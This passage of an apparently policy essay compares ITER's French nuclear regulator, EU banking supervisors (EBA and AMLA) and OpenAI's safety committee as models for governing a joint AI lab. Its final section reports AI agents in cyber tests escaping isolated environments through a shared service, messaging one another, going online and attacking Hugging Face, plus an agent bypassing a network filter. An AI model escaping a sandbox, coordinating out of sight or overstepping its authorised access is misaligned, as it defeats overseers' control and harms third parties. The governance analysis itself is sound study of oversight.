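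ASN's refusal ruled out welding while the shape errors and leaking pipes came to light, and it forced ITER to deal with the radiation and weight questions together. In early 2022 management still hoped to adjust the robotic welding procedure and keep to its schedule, so without the hold point it could have gone ahead. The evidence doesn't quite show that ASN prevented a disastrous weld, however. ITER itself had found the shape errors and told ASN about them, and it might also have found the leaking pipes before the second module was ready.

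Pietro Barabaschi, who became Director-General later in 2022, submitted a new plan to the Council in June 2024. *The ITER project progress* (Becoulet, 2025) reports that the plan moved full magnetic energy from 2033 to 2036, and the first use of ITER's real fuel, a mixture of deuterium and tritium, from 2035 to 2039. Tritium is the radioactive form of hydrogen that causes many of the safety problems. An amendment critical of the project in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, puts its cost at €25 billion, compared with an early estimate of €6.6 billion. The refusal cannot account for much of that increase, and its effect on the schedule is hard to separate from that of the repairs, which would have delayed assembly in any case.

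The Council had no vote on the hold point but had to deal with its consequences. *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development* (Barabaschi, 2025) reports that the Council endorsed the new plan's overall approach and approved the costs up to the end of 2028, subject to agreement from the member governments. The seven governments paid for a slower project and did not override ASN's decision.

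### Approval in stages

ITER has struggled to make a convincing safety case for the machine's whole life, partly because nobody knows exactly how much radioactive dust it will create or how much tritium its walls will absorb. Under the new plan, ITER therefore proposes to prove safety one stage at a time. It would start with ordinary hydrogen, move on to deuterium, and use the results to support its application to introduce tritium.

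Approval in stages is a sensible way to handle a machine whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, and a joint AI lab would probably need something similar. But each stage makes it harder for the regulator to refuse the next. By the time ITER asks to use tritium, its members will have paid for a complete reactor that they know works with safer fuels.

ITER's new assembly method has a similar effect, because ITER now intends to put all nine modules in the pit before welding them together in one campaign. The last sector reached the site on 2 October 2026, when six modules were already in the pit, and the last module should follow in mid-2027, according to OKDiario's *Europa tardó 16 años en fabricar su parte de la cámara* (2026). Nearly all the large parts are therefore on site or in place, more than four and a half years after ASN's refusal. ASNR confirmed in its report on 2025 that welding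 still needs its authorisation and that ITER planned to apply in 2026. If the regulator refuses again, it will stop a much more complete machine than it did in 2022.

In the same report, ASNR still criticises ITER for not finishing the reorganisation of its safety teams, for keeping poor records of safety work, and for paying too little attention to the combined effect of its many design changes. But it has also given ITER's managers something they badly wanted.

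French and European rules had classified the vessel as nuclear pressure equipment, a category designed for ordinary nuclear power stations, where hot water pushes outwards on the steel. In a tokamak, the magnetic forces are much larger than the pressure of the cooling water. Barabaschi had made changing the classification a priority, and ITER applied in March 2025. In April 2026, ASNR's *Décision nº 2026-DC-042 de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection* (2026) removed the vessel from the pressure equipment rules.

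The regulator's published reasons rest on the physics and on an exemption that French law already contained, which suggests that it did not give way to a persistent applicant, as a critic might think. The vessel remains under nuclear safety law, and ITER must hire an accredited third party to check its manufacture and installation. ITER must also define which flaws in the welds are acceptable. This leaves ITER to write an important standard, but the standard must take account of current engineering practice and rule out sudden rupture.

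### A French regulator for seven members

Placing the decision outside ITER protects it from the Council and the Director-General, but gives one country's institutions a great deal of power over a shared project. The other members have no vote on who runs the regulator. In 2024 the French president chose Pierre-Marie Abadie to succeed Doroszczuk, who had completed a six-year term, and a committee of the Assemblée nationale arranged hearings with both men. Appeals against the regulator's decisions also go to a French court.

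Several things help protect the regulator from pressure by the French government. Its commissioners serve six-year terms, a year longer than the French president's. They make formal decisions as a college, and three of them signed the 2026 ruling on the vessel. The regulator also publishes its reasons and its inspection letters, so the public might find out if a decision ignored its own experts.

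The government still controls the legal framework. It issues the decree that authorises the plant, and the regulator only advises on changes to that decree. In December 2025, for example, the economy minister sent ASNR a draft decree to enlarge the plant's official boundary and asked for its opinion (ASNR 2026). A government that wanted to help ITER could try to change the rules instead of pressuring the regulator.

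France has competing interests. It wants the project on its soil to succeed, and Europe pays the largest share. But France has also agreed to take over the site, the waste and the dismantling when the project ends, with money from ITER (Poole 2011, *Safety at ITER*). If ITER handles its radioactive waste badly, France will have to deal with the consequences.

ASN's refusal in 2022 is the best evidence that the regulator is independent of the French government, though a single decision cannot prove it. The application came from ITER's Director-General at the time, Bernard Bigot, who had earlier been the French government's representative for ITER and the head of France's atomic energy commission. A regulator controlled by the government would have been unlikely to turn him down.

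No other member seems to have publicly accused the regulator of favouring France or Europe. This is only weak evidence that it was impartial, since such a complaint might have stayed inside the Council. The repairs give some further reassurance, because the sectors that needed repair came from both South Korea, which made four of the nine, and Europe, which made five. The known complaint about the regulator concerns its rules. Barabaschi wrote of the need to "re-establish constructive relations" and to adapt a framework built for fission reactors, which any operator of a new kind of machine might say, whatever its nationality.

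The 2025 merger changed who checks the regulator's reasoning. Previously, ASN made the decisions and a separate body, the Institute for Radiological Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN), supplied much of the technical analysis. ASN's 2022 letter mentions discussions with IRSN's experts, whereas the 2026 ruling on the vessel relies on an opinion from ASNR's own safety directorate.

Having the experts in the same organisation may make decisions quicker and better informed, but it also removes a possible warning sign. If IRSN's experts had found a danger and ASN had approved the step anyway, both organisations would have had records of the disagreement. Now such a disagreement could end in an internal meeting. One ruling in ITER's favour, with published reasons, is far too little evidence that the merger has made the regulator more lenient. However, the merger shows that France can reorganise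 the safety authority of a seven-member project without the other six members having a vote.

### How much an AI lab could copy

A joint AI lab could copy Article 14 almost word for word. Its members would agree to obey the host state's law on AI safety, waive immunity for that purpose, and promise not to let the council interfere. But the French regulator could rely on a great deal that an AI regulator would lack.

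France had a detailed nuclear safety law before ITER applied for its licence, with limits on radiation doses, general rules for nuclear plants, and a settled procedure for objecting. ASN could point to a specific requirement that ITER had not met. Even so, the rules for pressure equipment fitted ITER badly, and changing how they applied to one component took 13 months from ITER's application. A regulator of frontier AI would have to invent many of its tests while the lab waited for an answer, and the lab would have a good chance of persuading it that each test was unsuitable.

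Expertise would be even harder to copy. ASN and IRSN had long supervised power stations, fuel, waste and research laboratories, so they could question ITER's calculations without depending on ITER's staff. Most people who understand frontier models in similar depth work for the companies that build them or would work for the joint lab. A new regulator might have to recruit from the organisation it supervised and might lose staff to it.

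ASN took almost a year to answer ITER's application, and the resulting halt has lasted more than four years. A fusion reactor will still be worth finishing after such a delay, but a frontier model might be obsolete before the regulator first answered, which would give the members a strong reason not to apply at all. They might also be able to avoid applying. ITER cannot move its reactor to another country, but a lab could train or run a model in a data centre outside the host's territory unless the treaty applied the host's rules there as well.

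The host's interests may be the most important difference between ITER and a joint AI lab. ITER is an experiment that will not supply electricity, and under its founding agreement all members share the scientific benefits equally. France, the host, would therefore gain little by approving an unsafe step early or by blocking a safe one to help a French competitor. The host of a joint AI lab might gain a military or commercial advantage from either decision. The host's inspectors would also see the lab's most valuable secrets, and the other members would have to trust the regulator not to pass them on.

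The members could try to avoid this by choosing a host with no large AI industry and no ambition to lead the field. Such a country would have less reason to abuse its position, but it would probably also have fewer people able to judge the lab's safety case.

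## The European Banking Authority and AMLA, where national regulators vote

In European bank supervision, national regulators voted on findings about one another, and each knew that a later finding might be about itself. The French regulator that judges ITER is not in this position, because it will never have to submit a reactor of its own to ITER's members for approval.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) is an EU agency that sets standards for bank supervision and checks how national regulators apply EU law, but does not supervise banks itself. The heads of the national bank regulators sit on its Board of Supervisors, with one vote per country. This Board corresponds to the council of a joint AI lab, although EU law requires its members to act independently in the interest of the whole Union and to take no instructions from any government.

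### How the Board judges a regulator

Since its creation in 2010, the EBA has had the power to investigate whether a national regulator has broken EU law. It can open an investigation on its own initiative, but *EU efforts to fight money laundering in the banking sector are fragmented* (European Court of Auditors, 2021) found that the EBA had never done so over money laundering. It had instead waited for requests from others, such as the European Commission, the EU's executive.

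EBA staff make preliminary enquiries and, if a formal investigation opens, gather the evidence. The EBA then convenes a panel of its chairperson and six Board members from countries not under investigation. The panel decides whether to propose a recommendation stating that the regulator broke the law, and the full Board accepts or rejects the proposal by simple majority. If the regulator does not then correct the breach, the Commission can issue a formal opinion on what the regulator must do.

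The Board found a breach once, in July 2018, when it issued a recommendation to Malta's financial intelligence unit in a case about Pilatus Bank. The Commission followed up when it judged the unit's response inadequate. But the unit had no seat on the Board. Malta's member came from a different agency, as the EBA pointed out to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions. The Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Banking Authority's refusal to grant public access* lists only one other such investigation, which concerned two regulators whose people sat on the Board.

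### Thirteen votes to one

In 2018 Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, admitted that €200 billion of suspicious transactions had passed through its Estonian branch between 2007 and 2015. The Danish and Estonian regulators publicly blamed each other, as Gronholt-Pedersen (2019) reported for Reuters.

In September 2018 the Commission asked the EBA to investigate both regulators, and the EBA opened a formal case on 18 February 2019. Few regulators seem to have wanted to judge their colleagues. The minutes of the February 2019 Board meeting record that a call for candidates for the breach panel "did not generate any interest" (European Banking Authority, 2019).

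EBA staff identified four breaches of EU directives on banking and money laundering between 2007 and 2014, and the panel put a draft recommendation to the Board. The Board rejected it on 16 April 2019. The EBA's *EBA closes investigation into possible breach of Union law* (2019), a short notice published the next day, did not include the reasons for the decision or the vote count.

The voting record came out in October 2021, after a complaint to the Ombudsman. Only France had voted for the recommendation, and thirteen countries had voted against it: Belgium, Cyprus, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Sweden. The other 14 abstained or were absent, according to MLex's *Danske laundering probe saw Danish, Estonian supervisors vote on their own case* (2021). Vixio's *Estonia And Denmark Regulators Helped Vote Down EBA's Proposal*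 (2021) reports 12 abstentions, including Germany and Ireland.

Denmark and Estonia had therefore voted on their own conduct. The Ombudsman considered this a conflict of interest, and new EBA rules adopted in January 2020 require members with such a conflict to stay out of the discussion and the vote. These rules would not have changed the result, since the recommendation would still have lost by 11 votes to one without the two accused regulators. The abstentions mattered more, because if 11 of the 12 abstaining countries had sided with France, the recommendation would have lost 13 to 12 with Denmark and Estonia voting but passed 12 to 11 without them.

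The panel's own members did not stand by the draft either. Six of them came from national regulators, but only one regulator voted for it. Some may have opposed it inside the panel, but a majority presumably agreed to send it to the Board, and most of that majority must then have not supported it. Belgium voted against it even though Jo Swyngedouw, the EBA's interim chairperson who had presented the case, was Belgian.

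### The reasons for voting no

The European Banking Authority's *Board of Supervisors meeting* (2019), the minutes of the April meeting, summarise the debate without naming most speakers. A number of members accepted that, with hindsight, the two regulators had made mistakes, but doubted that the mistakes broke the law. Their main objections were these:

- The directives did not impose duties on regulators that were "clear and unconditional" enough to support a finding of breach.
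- The case was old, and the draft might be judging conduct from 2007 to 2014 by later standards.
- The facts were open to dispute. Many members thought the two regulators had cooperated well, and that the draft relied too heavily on information from a country outside the EU.
- The timetable was too short. Some panel members complained about how far the panel had been involved in assessing the two regulators' replies to its draft.

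Some members would have preferred a peer review or a report on lessons learned, which could have disclosed the failings without calling them illegal. The recommendation's only supporter replied that the breach procedure was not criminal law, and that a finding was not a punishment because it led only to recommendations for better supervision.

Jesper Berg, the head of the Danish regulator, welcomed the result. He called the events in Estonia "very grave" in a statement by the Danish FSA (2019), but said that his agency had followed EU law and that the procedure was wrong for such an old case. When the voting record came out, he told MLex that the rules at the time allowed him to vote, that most EU bodies let countries vote on matters close to them, and that the large majority showed there had been no breach. The Estonian regulator pointed out that it had ordered Danske to improve its controls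 in 2015 and later closed the branch.

The legal objection is serious, because directives leave each country to write its own detailed rules, and two regulators can reasonably disagree about what a directive requires. Even the auditors, who were highly critical of the Board, thought that EU money-laundering law relied too much on directives. They recommended regulations, which apply directly. An independent tribunal might have rejected the draft on the same legal ground.

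The claim that the two regulators had cooperated well is harder to accept, because they were blaming each other in public. Berg also argues from the size of the majority, but this assumes that the voters were impartial, which is the point in dispute.

### Pressure on the panel

In Special Report 13/2021, the European Court of Auditors examined how the EBA handled money-laundering cases. The report does not name the banks, but the second EBA investigation it describes can only be the one into Danske. The auditors judged the staff's investigation comprehensive. They also found written evidence of attempts to lobby panel members during the panel's deliberations. The law forbade other public bodies from influencing Board members, but the EBA's rules for breach investigations did not specify whether a Board member could approach colleagues on the panel, or how those colleagues should respond.

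The auditors do not identify the lobbyists or show that the lobbying changed anyone's vote. A heading in their report describes the EBA's decisions as influenced by national interests, but a summary carried by IEU Monitoring says only that they "might have been". The summary is closer to the evidence, since the panel sent its draft to the Board despite the lobbying.

Earlier findings support the auditors' conclusion that national regulators were "too dominant" in the EBA. In 2014 the Commission concluded that the EBA's decisions sometimes favoured national interests over European ones, and in 2019 the auditors made a similar criticism of its bank stress tests. The Danske vote fits that pattern, although stress tests and findings of breach are quite different kinds of decision.

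Secrecy may have made lobbying easier. The EBA at first refused to release the votes, arguing that publication would expose Board members to pressure from banks and from people who expected them to defend national interests. The Ombudsman replied that secrecy made pressure from colleagues more likely, because nobody outside could see who had given way to it. Both kinds of pressure are plausible, but the auditors had documents showing that the panel was lobbied, while the Ombudsman found that the EBA had not shown that outside pressure existed.

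### Mutual protection

Pervenche Berès, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on reforming the EBA and its sister agencies, thought that the regulators "wanted to bury the scandal and protect each other", according to social-ecologie.eu's *Danske Bank the scandal proves the urgent need of independent authorities*. Nobody has published evidence that the regulators agreed to do this, but they did not need an agreement, because a regulator that voted yes would gain very little for itself and would lower the standard of proof for the next case, in which it might be the accused.

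It was easy to imagine a similar case against another regulator. In February 2019 Kilvar Kessler, who chaired the Estonian regulator, expressed confidence that the EBA would put other regulators with similar cases through "the same thorough process", EU Reporter noted. During the April debate, members said that similar criticism could be directed at other supervisors whose banks had failed or committed extensive breaches. This may have been a plea for fairness, since it would be wrong to single out two regulators for a common failing. But it also reminded everyone in the room that a yes vote might expose them to the same criticism later.

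European CEO lists Swedbank (based in Sweden), Nordea (Finland), ING (the Netherlands) and Deutsche Bank (Germany) among the other banks caught up in money-laundering scandals at about that time. Sweden, Finland and the Netherlands voted against the finding, and Germany abstained. France voted for it even though it also had large banks that might one day embarrass its regulator, so self-interest does not explain every vote.

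The Board's rejection of the Danske finding in effect closed two more money-laundering cases before anyone investigated them. The Commission had sent the EBA two further requests, which the EBA took 13 and 26 months to answer. It declined to investigate either, saying the Danske decision left no substantial prospect of success.

When the World Bank's directors set aside the Cambodian finding, they protected their own institution. The national regulators who voted at the EBA had a more personal interest, because each ran an agency that might need the same protection. A rule that bars only the accused regulator from voting leaves the decision to others who share that interest.

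### A smaller board with the final say

The Commission responded in 2021 by proposing a new agency. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1620* (2024) created it as the Authority for Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism (AMLA), based in Frankfurt. AMLA will directly supervise a limited number of high-risk financial firms and oversee the national authorities that supervise the rest.

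National regulators still sit on AMLA's General Board, where each country has one vote. But an Executive Board, made up of AMLA's Chair and five full-time members, makes the decisions on supervised firms. According to AMLA, it also makes the decisions addressed to individual national supervisors, so a case like Danske would now go to these six people instead of the accused regulators' peers.

The table shows who has power over the five full-time members. The Council of the European Union, in which national ministers vote, appoints them by qualified majority, a weighted vote that no government can win or block alone.

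| Lever | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Appointment | The Commission draws up a shortlist, the General Board proposes names from it, Parliament approves them and the Council appoints |
| Renewal, once only | The General Board assesses the members and may propose a second term, Parliament approves it and the Council decides |
| Dismissal | The Council, for serious misconduct or if a member no longer meets the conditions for the job |
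| Budget | The Executive Board adopts a draft, but depends on the EU's general budget and on fees from supervised firms |
| Access to information | AMLA's supervisory teams, and a central database that national supervisors must supply |
| Final say | The Executive Board |

The Chair's appointment differs slightly, because the Commission proposes the candidate and the General Board can only hold hearings and give an opinion.

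When the Executive Board prepares a decision on a supervised firm, the General Board may give its opinion. The Executive Board can depart from this opinion but must give detailed written reasons. The regulator from the firm's home country may join the discussion but must leave before the vote. This lets the Executive Board hear from the person who probably knows the firm best, without letting that person vote or see how the others vote.

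The General Board keeps considerable influence over the rules. It adopts AMLA's guidelines and votes on draft technical standards, including parts of the method for rating firms' risk. The Commission must then adopt the standards, and either Parliament or the Council can block them. National regulators therefore help write the tests that AMLA applies, before they know exactly which firms will fail. This resembles the division of labour suggested earlier for a joint lab, in which the council sets the tolerable level of risk and the safety authority judges each model against it.

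AMLA's members also have to act independently and refuse instructions. The EBA's Board had the same duty, and it did not prevent the lobbying, so the wording alone is unlikely to help much. The more important change is that AMLA's decision-makers do not run national agencies while they vote. After leaving, they may not work for a supervised firm for 18 months, or for any other employer if the job could conflict with AMLA's interests. The rule does not name national regulators, so whether a member could return directly to one may depend on how AMLA interprets it.

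### The weak point is renewal

Full-time members of the Executive Board serve four years. In the fourth year, the General Board, or a committee of some of its members and a Commission representative, assesses their performance. Only the General Board can then propose a second term. A member who wants a second term therefore has a reason to avoid offending national regulators, including those whose supervision AMLA has found inadequate. The World Bank's Inspection Panel avoids this problem by giving its members a single five-year term.

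The timing is awkward because the Executive Board may be making its first difficult decisions while national regulators are considering its members' future. Four of the five members took office on 1 June 2025, so their assessment will fall between June 2028 and May 2029. AMLA expects that in 2028 the General Board will begin giving opinions on decisions about supervised firms.

A small board also gives lobbyists fewer people to persuade. AMLA's board decides by simple majority and the Chair breaks ties, so if all six members vote, three votes are enough when they include the Chair's. At the EBA, a finding against a regulator needed a majority of 28 countries. That made it hard to pass a wrongful finding, but in 2019 it was just as hard to pass any finding. AMLA's smaller board makes it easier to pass findings, whether or not they are justified.

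Supporters of the old arrangement could argue that national regulators understand the practical work better than six officials in Frankfurt, and will cooperate more willingly with decisions they helped make. AMLA keeps some of these benefits through the General Board's opinions and the home regulator's part in the discussion. But a regulator loses protection it might deserve when its critics misunderstand the local law, although a good opinion from the General Board could still persuade the Executive Board.

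### An agency still to be tested

AMLA has spent its first two years mainly on setting itself up. Bruna Szego became Chair in early 2025, and the General Board first met that March. Two parliamentary committees questioned the candidates for the Executive Board in public and then voted by secret ballot. They approved Simonas Krėpšta of Lithuania, for example, by 76 votes to two, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs approve executive board for future AMLA*. One of the five later withdrew, and the committees confirmed Hennie Verbeek-Kusters as the replacement in December 2025. AMLA has also adopted rules of procedure for the Executive Board, hired an executive director, and signed cooperation agreements with the European Central Bank and with the EBA and its sister agencies.

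The other three members who started in June 2025 came from Denmark, Ireland and Spain (O'Donoghue, 2025), so two of the first four were from countries that had voted against the Danske finding. This shows how small Europe's pool of specialists is, though it isn't evidence against either person. A board can free its members from national duties more easily than it can remove the influence of their national careers.

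AMLA's direct supervision has not begun, so its Executive Board has not yet taken a decision on a directly supervised firm. Nobody can know how the Board will treat a large bank with a protective government, or how often it will depart from the General Board's opinions. AMLA might find fault with a national supervisor before then, through its oversight role, which would be a closer test of whether it has avoided the EBA's problem. The Regulation is due for review by the end of 2030, when there may be only three years of direct supervision to examine.

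### Members with AI programmes of their own

A joint lab's council would face the EBA's problem if the safety authority also judged its members' national AI programmes. Several proposals imply that it would. Forethought's draft rewards countries that agree not to train frontier models themselves, and someone would have to check that they keep the promise. If the authority reported that one member had secretly exceeded the limit, eleven other governments would vote on the report, including some with programmes close to the limit. They could reject the finding by arguing that the rule was unclear or that the evidence came from a foreign intelligence service. Either objection might be sound, but outsiders would have trouble telling whether it was.

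Even if the authority judged only the joint lab, its findings would set precedents. If it refused to release a model because the model could plan cyberattacks, a member whose national laboratory was about to release a similar model would have to explain why its own was safe. That member might prefer a narrower finding or no finding at all.

Governments with AI programmes are also rivals, which bank regulators mostly are not, and rivalry could make them less willing to protect each other. A government might vote to condemn another country's programme to slow a competitor down. The joint lab's council could then shield its members in some cases and punish them in others, depending on who was accused and how many of the others had something to hide.

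AMLA's structure would help in both situations, because the people voting on a finding would not be running a national programme at the same time. National experts could still comment on a draft, and the country concerned could respond to the evidence and then leave the room. However, a joint lab would do better to give its decision-makers a single longer term than to let member states decide whether to reappoint them. It would also need substitutes for the Commission and the Parliament, which share the power of appointment with national governments at AMLA and have no equivalent in most proposals for a joint lab.

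## OpenAI's safety committee, a body placed on the company's board

OpenAI already has the kind of safety authority a joint AI lab would need, a Safety and Security Committee that can stop the release of a frontier model. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. That board corresponds roughly to a joint lab's council, while the chief executive, Sam Altman, and his staff correspond to its management. OpenAI has no member states, so the case mainly concerns pressure from management.

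### An approval board shared with Microsoft

OpenAI had earlier shared part of the decision to release a model with Microsoft, its largest investor. The companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models for major risks beforehand. In June 2024 Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times*, citing former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied the claim but later confirmed that it had run the test without the board reviewing it first.

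A board shared by two companies should be harder for either one to control, but both companies stood to gain from an early launch, and the board could review a model only if somebody submitted it. One incident shows that a company could avoid review by not submitting a model, but it doesn't establish how the board usually worked.

### From advice to a veto

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024. It was led by directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive, according to OpenAI (2024). CIO Dive reported that the company's chief scientist and its heads of preparedness, alignment science and security also had seats. More than half of the members therefore belonged to or worked for the management whose decisions they were reviewing. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and it had 90 days to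 produce the first ones.

After those 90 days, OpenAI changed the committee's membership and powers. *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, September 2024) announced an independent board committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman was no longer a member. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests of each major model, and it could delay a release until they had dealt with its concerns. It had already reviewed the tests of o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model, before its launch. Quartz reported that the committee would oversee launches "alongside the full board", which left open whether the board could overrule the committee. OpenAI (2025) later described the power to delay as the committee's own.

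### What the attorneys general required

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company committed to a public purpose as well as to making money. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates, supervise charities and could have objected to the restructuring. Each set conditions for letting it go ahead.

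The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises the Delaware conditions, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the signed California ones, which largely match. The committee stays with the nonprofit and can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The company must also sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. When the company's directors decide such matters, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity, and not the stockholders' profits.

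| Lever | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Appointment | The nonprofit's board |
| Dismissal | Presumably the nonprofit's board; the conditions set no special protection for members |
| Budget | The company must supply the staff and technology the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge; the nonprofit's board settles disagreements |
| Access to information | The chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the safety information that the company's directors receive |
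| Final say | The committee, over releases; its approval right over other safety decisions depends on an unpublished contract |

These terms leave management with little formal power over the committee. But the committee's access to information is limited, because the chair's guaranteed access depends on what management tells the company's board. If a warning never leaves the research department, neither the directors nor the chair will hear of it. The committee can ask for more information, but only if it knows there is something to ask about.

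The attorneys general make the arrangement harder to undo, but they do not choose the committee's members or review its findings. The nonprofit must notify California before it materially changes the committee's authority, and the San Francisco Superior Court handles disputes about the memorandum. The notice requirement gives the state no veto, so the nonprofit's board could still weaken the committee, but not without the state's knowledge. No outside authority had a similar role when the World Bank Group's directors told their watchdog to suspend its microfinance cases.

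### Directors on both boards

The main weakness in this design is that almost the same people sit on the nonprofit's board and the company's board. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by groups that had criticised the restructuring, published a check of OpenAI's compliance with the conditions. At that time, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter was also a director of the company. The committee consists of the nonprofit's directors, so all its members except Kolter, the chair, must also have helped to govern the company they were checking.

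The conditions require these directors to put the mission first on safety questions and to take yearly training in their duties to each board, provided by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. The European Banking Authority's voters had a comparable duty to be independent, but somebody still lobbied the panel on Danske Bank. Management could influence an OpenAI director without a lobbyist, because the director would already have heard its case for a launch at the company's own board meeting.

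Directors who sit only on the nonprofit's board have a milder form of the same conflict. The nonprofit's stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion, so a long delay to an important model could reduce the money available for its charitable work.

The attorneys general required that, by late October 2026, a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board. Paul Christiano's appointment appears to meet that condition. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join its board and the committee, and attend the company's board as a non-voting observer. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, and led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021. He advises the US government's centre for testing AI models, where he will stay out of all model evaluations and all matters concerning OpenAI. The committee gains a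 member who can question the company's researchers on technical details, though a foreign government might not regard him as neutral. A joint lab would often face that objection if it recruited its judges from the small group of people who understand frontier models.

The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time for the nonprofit on overseeing the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation. He had been asked about safety research, so he may not have meant to describe the committee. Still, a few directors with no staff of their own have to rely on management to run the tests and summarise them.

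When the attorneys general announced their conditions, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter gave some such evidence in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He added that its requests for more data had held up releases on many other occasions, and that nobody had resisted.

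This is the best public evidence that the committee affects what OpenAI does. It is hard to interpret without knowing which models were delayed, why, or for how long. Management may have accepted the requests because it respected the committee, or because they barely affected its plans. A better test would be a long delay to an important model that management wanted to release.

### The warnings before the July attack

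In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems when working as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents ran in isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet, but they found flaws in a shared software service, used it to leave messages for one another, and got online. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for help with the test. Not For Private Gain reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages and around 700 of them took part in the attack.

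OpenAI's staff had already seen several warning signs. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, in late May an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to the cyber tests, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July staff discovered that someone had gained administrator-level control of the shared service. They closed the routes they knew about and the tests resumed on 7 July, but the agents were back online the next day.

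Nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew about any of this before the attack. It probably did not, because the managers who handled the 5 July alarm had not understood the significance of the message board and so could hardly have explained it to the directors.

The committee's best-known power, halting a release, would not have helped much either, because the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The approval right over "actions relating to safety and security" might cover internal tests, but outsiders cannot tell without seeing the contract. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed expert board would avoid this gap by requiring approval before anyone uses a model inside the project.

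Even with clear authority over internal tests, a part-time committee could not answer an alarm within the hour, but it could insist on advance rules for which events stop a run and who may restart it. OpenAI seems to have lacked clear rules of this kind. Its technical report says the company still had to clarify who may pause work and who may approve restarting it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a new rule for the most severe alerts, under which responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Like CERN's rule for jobs that exceed their estimated radiation dose, this protects the person on duty, who no longer has to justify interrupting an expensive experiment.

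After the attack, OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee", and a spokesperson repeated this to Fortune (2026). According to the technical report, the investigation and repairs also went through OpenAI's usual safety governance, which consists of the committee and, below it, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that makes recommendations to management. OpenAI has not published what the committee asked for or whether it changed anything in management's plan.

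### Who ordered the pauses?

OpenAI then slowed its own work to an unusual degree. Immediately after the attack, it stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers, and restored this access case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its Preparedness Framework, which links risk levels to safeguards. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

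Somebody at OpenAI was willing to give up time and money for these safety measures. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions great cost and delays to research, and estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

OpenAI's posts do not identify the person or body that made these decisions. The August post on pacing development describes them as "ours" and never names the committee. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, explains the delays, the restart of the large run, and why the company now considered Astra safe enough to release, but it does not name the committee either. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Under the 2024 rules, the committee should have been briefed on Astra's safety tests before the release. It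 may well have approved the release, but *Path to Astra* does not explain the committee's part in the decision.

At the time of the release, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not yet specify safeguards for a model at the Critical level. OpenAI was supposed to add them before any model reached that level, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that it was still rewriting the document. Not For Private Gain objects that management was improvising its safeguards when it needed them. OpenAI could reply that it tested the safeguards hard and described them in public. But an independent judge matters more than usual when the people who want to launch a model also decide, at the last minute, what would make it safe enough.

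OpenAI paused work again within weeks. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused most other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. If the first account is right, the network protections that OpenAI had strengthened before restarting its large run in August could still be bypassed. It would help to know who approved the restart and whether anyone objected.

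On 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off, because a model that is too careful about its scope may give up as soon as a task gets hard. The timing was inconvenient, since the announcement came a day before the company's annual developer conference, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Jain is part of management, and the CBS News article does not mention the board's safety committee.

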